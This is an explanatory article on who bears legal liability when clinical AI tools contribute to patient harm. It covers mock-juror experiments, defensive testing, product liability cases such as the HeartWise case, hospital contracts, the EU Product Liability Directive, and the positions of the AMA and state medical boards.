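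The radiologist made the same error on the same scan in every version, but the verdicts differed. A flag is a reason to look again, so it is reasonable to expect more care from a radiologist who received one. But jurors also judge with unfair hindsight, because they know that this flag was right, while the radiologist knew only that many flags are wrong.

Information about error rates reduced the penalty. Among participants who learned that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist fell from half to a third if they also heard the AI's false omission rate. Bernstein's explanation is that people assume AI gets everything right, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That fits cases where the AI flagged a bleed. When the AI missed the bleed too, it seems more likely that participants thought the bleed was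 probably hard to see, since the tool rarely overlooks one.

The false discovery rate could help defend a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, 84% of flags were false, and a jury that knew this might understand why the radiologist doubted one more. But the defence would need the rate at the radiologist's hospital, which is available only if the hospital has measured it. A low rate could help the patient instead. If only 10% of the hospital's flags were false, dismissing one after a quick look would be hard to justify.

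Ignoring a series of warnings would be even harder to explain. In *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the eight-case analysis, describes a scene in which a doctor admits under cross-examination to having ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. If the system produces dozens of false alerts a day, the defence will have to show the jury those too.

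### One read or two

The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

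If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 points, so the effect is probably real but could be modest. The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, and the second to the 56% for a radiologist who worked without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, though comparing separate experiments gives only a rough guide.

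The radiologist who read the scan twice had spent more effort on it and had also formed an opinion without the AI. Jurors may have valued either, and the study did not examine their reasons. It also didn't test whether two reads find more bleeds. A hospital that wants the legal benefit would need a time-stamped record of the first read to prove it happened, and would have to pay for the extra reading time.

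### Older experiments and their limits

Earlier studies were more reassuring for doctors who disagree with a computer. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults judged doctors in versions of the eight cases where the patient was injured. Participants considered a doctor who had followed either standard care or the AI's unusual advice fairly reasonable. Participants were less sure about a doctor who had rejected unusual advice that turned out to be right. In a 2006 experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, people blamed a doctor who had defied a computer's advice about as much as one who had not used a computer.

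These results do not necessarily contradict Bernstein's. The doctors in the 2021 study who rejected the AI's unusual advice had given standard care, which is a good defence in itself. Bernstein's radiologists had overlooked something on a scan, and had only their own reading to justify disagreeing with the AI's flag. People's expectations of AI may also have changed since 2006, or even since 2021.

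All of these experiments are much simpler than a trial. Participants read a short summary and answer alone, without hearing days of testimony from opposing experts, having a judge explain the law, or deliberating with eleven other people. Most real claims settle or end before they reach a jury, and US doctors win most of the malpractice cases that go to trial. The 72.9% figure therefore does not predict how often radiologists would lose. The differences between versions are more informative, because every participant had the same simplified facts apart from the detail the researchers changed.

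Bernstein's two studies also cover only missed abnormalities, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false positive from the AI and sent a healthy patient for a risky procedure.

### The incentive to order another test

A radiologist who thinks an AI flag is wrong can dismiss it or order another test. The test protects the radiologist if the flag was right. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both of Bernstein's studies, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that, as a result, patients experience anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary follow-up.

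A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be:

Added expected loss = chance of disease × chance that a miss leads to a claim × rise in the chance of losing × damages

If the radiologist still thinks there is a 1% chance that the patient has a bleed, dismissing the AI's flag carries a legal risk that can be estimated. In Bernstein's experiment, the flag raised the chance of losing a malpractice claim by 22.9 percentage points. If the same increase applies here and, for illustration, every miss leads to a claim and damages are $1 million, the flag adds 0.01 × 1 × 0.229 × $1,000,000, or $2,290, to the expected cost of dismissing it. If one miss in ten leads to a claim, it adds $229.

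The expected legal cost therefore depends as much on the assumed claim rate as on the jurors. Assuming one miss in ten leads to a claim, dismissing the finding would have an expected legal cost of $500 if the AI had also missed the bleed and $729 if the AI had flagged it. The flag increases the legal pressure by almost half, but there is already considerable pressure without it.

If a repeat scan cost $300, it would seem worthwhile compared with $2,290 but not with $229. But radiologists rarely make this comparison, because an insurer usually pays the damages and the patient or the patient's insurer pays for the scan. Ordering the scan helps the radiologist avoid years of litigation and damage to their reputation, so even a small legal risk can justify a test that costs them nothing.

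Some of these tests are worthwhile. By the threshold for action, testing at a 1% chance of disease is justified if missing the disease does more than 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary test. That could be true of a repeat head scan, but probably not of a lung biopsy. A test is defensive when the doctor orders it mainly to reduce legal risk and its likely benefit to the patient does not justify it.

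Tools that raise many false flags make the problem worse. The tool in the 1,000-scan example raised 98. If radiologists felt unable to dismiss any flag without another test, about one patient in ten would have an unnecessary test, and the hospital might record the change as greater acceptance of AI advice.

### Suing the developer

An injured patient might also sue the company that made the AI. Under US product liability law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it took all possible care. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. An AI trained almost entirely on white patients, and sold without disclosing this, might be defective in both its design and its warnings.

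Most courts have hesitated to apply product liability rules to health care software. They have tended to see it as a service that gives recommendations, with the doctor making the decision. The more the doctor's review counts as a real decision, the weaker the claim against the developer. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) describes whether software is a "product" as one of several questions that litigation is still testing. Another concerns the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. It is unclear how this doctrine applies to software that keeps changing after the sale.

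Patients can also sue for ordinary negligence, and these claims do not always fail early. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) describes a doctor who entered several orders in an electronic record and used an "approve all" button instead of scrolling through them. As a result, nobody monitored the patient continuously, and she suffered a permanent disability. She settled with the hospital and sued the software's developer over its design and lack of warnings. A trial judge ruled for the developer, partly because the software met government standards, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, so the developer could face a claim even though a doctor had pressed the button.

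FDA approval protects some developers from state lawsuits. The US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state claims about the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market as "substantially equivalent" to an older one. Most AI devices took that route, so their makers generally lack the protection. Makers of decision support software that is exempt from device regulation lack it too.

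### The HeartWise case

The closest thing to a leading case comes from Alabama and concerns software with fixed rules. After his father died of a heart defect, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in 2015 to find out whether he had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart muscle disease.

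Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, summarises the outcome of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia): the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The state supreme court's judgment of May 2023 is more complicated, although the licence did matter. It gave the clinic the final decision on patient care, so the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists.

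The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because of how Sampson's widow had argued it. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software, but she had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her original complaint did not include that claim. Her own cardiology expert declined to criticise HeartWise. The expert thought that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on a man of 29.

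The court let much of the rest of the case continue. It revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because a jury could reasonably find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. A brochure had promised that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because there was no evidence that the HeartWise materials in its waiting room had changed Sampson's decision. The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors only because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. It did not decide whether anyone had been negligent or committed fraud.

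A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on a clause about medical decisions for complete protection. The clause narrowed HeartWise's duties, but a patient with evidence of faulty rules or bad data entry might have won, and the clause did not protect the company against claims over its advertising. Doctors can also learn from the case. One of the two doctors who owned the clinic testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and a label of "normal" had apparently been accepted in place of a reading.

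### Hospitals and their contracts

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital can still be liable if it presented the doctor to the patient as its own.

A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness, for example in choosing a tool. Courts have not settled how much a hospital must check. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about faulty jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital automatically liable for a product the surgeon had selected. The court left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, but said such a duty would be unwise if hospitals only repeated the FDA's work at greater expense. That objection is weaker for exempt software, which the FDA has not reviewed, and for problems that appear only in local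 data. For example, the hospital may be the only party able to discover that most of a tool's flags on its wards are false.

Audits can also create evidence against the hospital, since a report showing that clinicians catch few of the tool's errors would support a claim by any patient harmed by one. Some managers may prefer to avoid audits for this reason, which is a poor strategy because a patient could argue that a careful hospital would have done them, and any errors would continue in the meantime.

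Medical Economics notes that vendor contracts can shift liability before a case reaches court. They commonly do this through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the court holds the developer responsible for 60% and the hospital for 40%. If the hospital indemnifies the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million. If the developer indemnifies the hospital but the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $50,000, the hospital still pays $350,000 of its $400,000 share.

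Contracts can also place liability on the developer. Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries its system causes. A hospital could take this as a sign that the company trusts its product. A doctor should ask who is liable under the contract and whether their own malpractice policy covers the use of AI, as Price and colleagues advised in 2019.

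### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, while US courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market. Under it, a patient injured by defective software can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

Several of its rules bear directly on clinical AI:

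- The manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person under national law.
- A contract cannot remove the manufacturer's liability to the patient.
- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from things it still controls, such as updates.
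- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

In Europe, therefore, a licence that leaves decisions to doctors should protect a developer much less than HeartWise's did. But the patient still has to establish a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. If a developer discloses that its tool misses 10% of bleeds, the tool isn't necessarily defective because it missed one. Courts will have to decide how accurate a diagnostic AI must be, and how much to count a doctor's expected review when judging its safety.

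The directive does not change the rules on when a doctor is negligent, which each country sets for itself. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Positions on dividing liability

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, puts responsibility mainly on the doctor. Under guidance it adopted in 2024, doctors answer for the decision even if their employer supplied the AI, and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. A doctor who fails to apply human judgment to an AI's output violates a professional duty. Payne reports that the guidance does not bind the state boards, which can adopt all, part or none of it.

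There is a good case for this position. The doctor is often the only person involved who can examine the patient, and a doctor who cannot blame the software has a strong reason to check it. The patient also has one obvious person to hold to account, without having to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty code.

The AMA wants doctors, developers and health care organisations to share responsibility, and its October 2026 framework gives each of them distinct duties. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's main argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside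 their control.

In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also said that organisations that require doctors to use a particular tool should be responsible for the harmful errors that result, and that AI companies should have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify.

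The AMA's argument is strongest when a hospital requires the tool, because a doctor who isn't allowed to switch it off, change its threshold or see its inputs has little power to prevent its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failing system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. At Penda Health, for example, some warnings reached clinicians too late. A log that recorded only the warning and the unchanged decision would have made those clinicians look careless.

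The proposed legal shield is harder to defend, and depends heavily on what "as intended" means. The AMA also insists that physician oversight is essential, and many tools are exempt from FDA regulation only because their makers intend doctors to check the advice independently. If using a tool as intended includes that check, the shield protects doctors who checked carefully and still missed the error, but negligence law often protects them already. If it means only using the tool for the right kind of patient, the shield would also protect doctors who accepted all of the tool's advice. And if US courts continued to treat software as a service, a patient might be unable to recover damages from either the doctor or the developer.

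Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs, because hospitals often can't examine the systems closely enough to find flaws. This is fair for faults in the model, but less convincing for the choice of threshold, the number of alerts or the time allowed for each case, all of which hospitals influence or control. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has focused on regulation rather than lawsuits. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Developers can also reasonably argue that hospitals hold most of the data on patient outcomes. But a company that resists monitoring has a weak argument that someone else should have noticed its product's faults.

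Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, suggested that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. He told the trade magazine TechNation that this would often be the developer, the vendor or the buyer. The principle could decide many of these disputes, and it would sometimes make the doctor liable too.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
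| The developer tested the model on too narrow a group of patients and did not disclose this | Developer |
| An update made the model worse | Developer, and the hospital if its monitoring should have shown the change |
| The hospital used the tool on patients it did not suit | Hospital, and any doctor who knew or should have known |
| Warnings arrived after the patient had left | Developer or hospital, depending on the cause of the delay |
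| The doctor had 30 seconds to review each case | Hospital |
| The doctor had the time and information to spot an obvious error but did not look | Doctor |

Many cases would involve more than one of these failures, and a court can divide the damages between the parties. To do so, it needs to know which version of the software was running, what the doctor saw and when, how long they had to decide, and why they decided as they did. Hospitals and developers hold most of those records, so a doctor who overrode the advice may have little evidence of their own beyond a written note of the reason.
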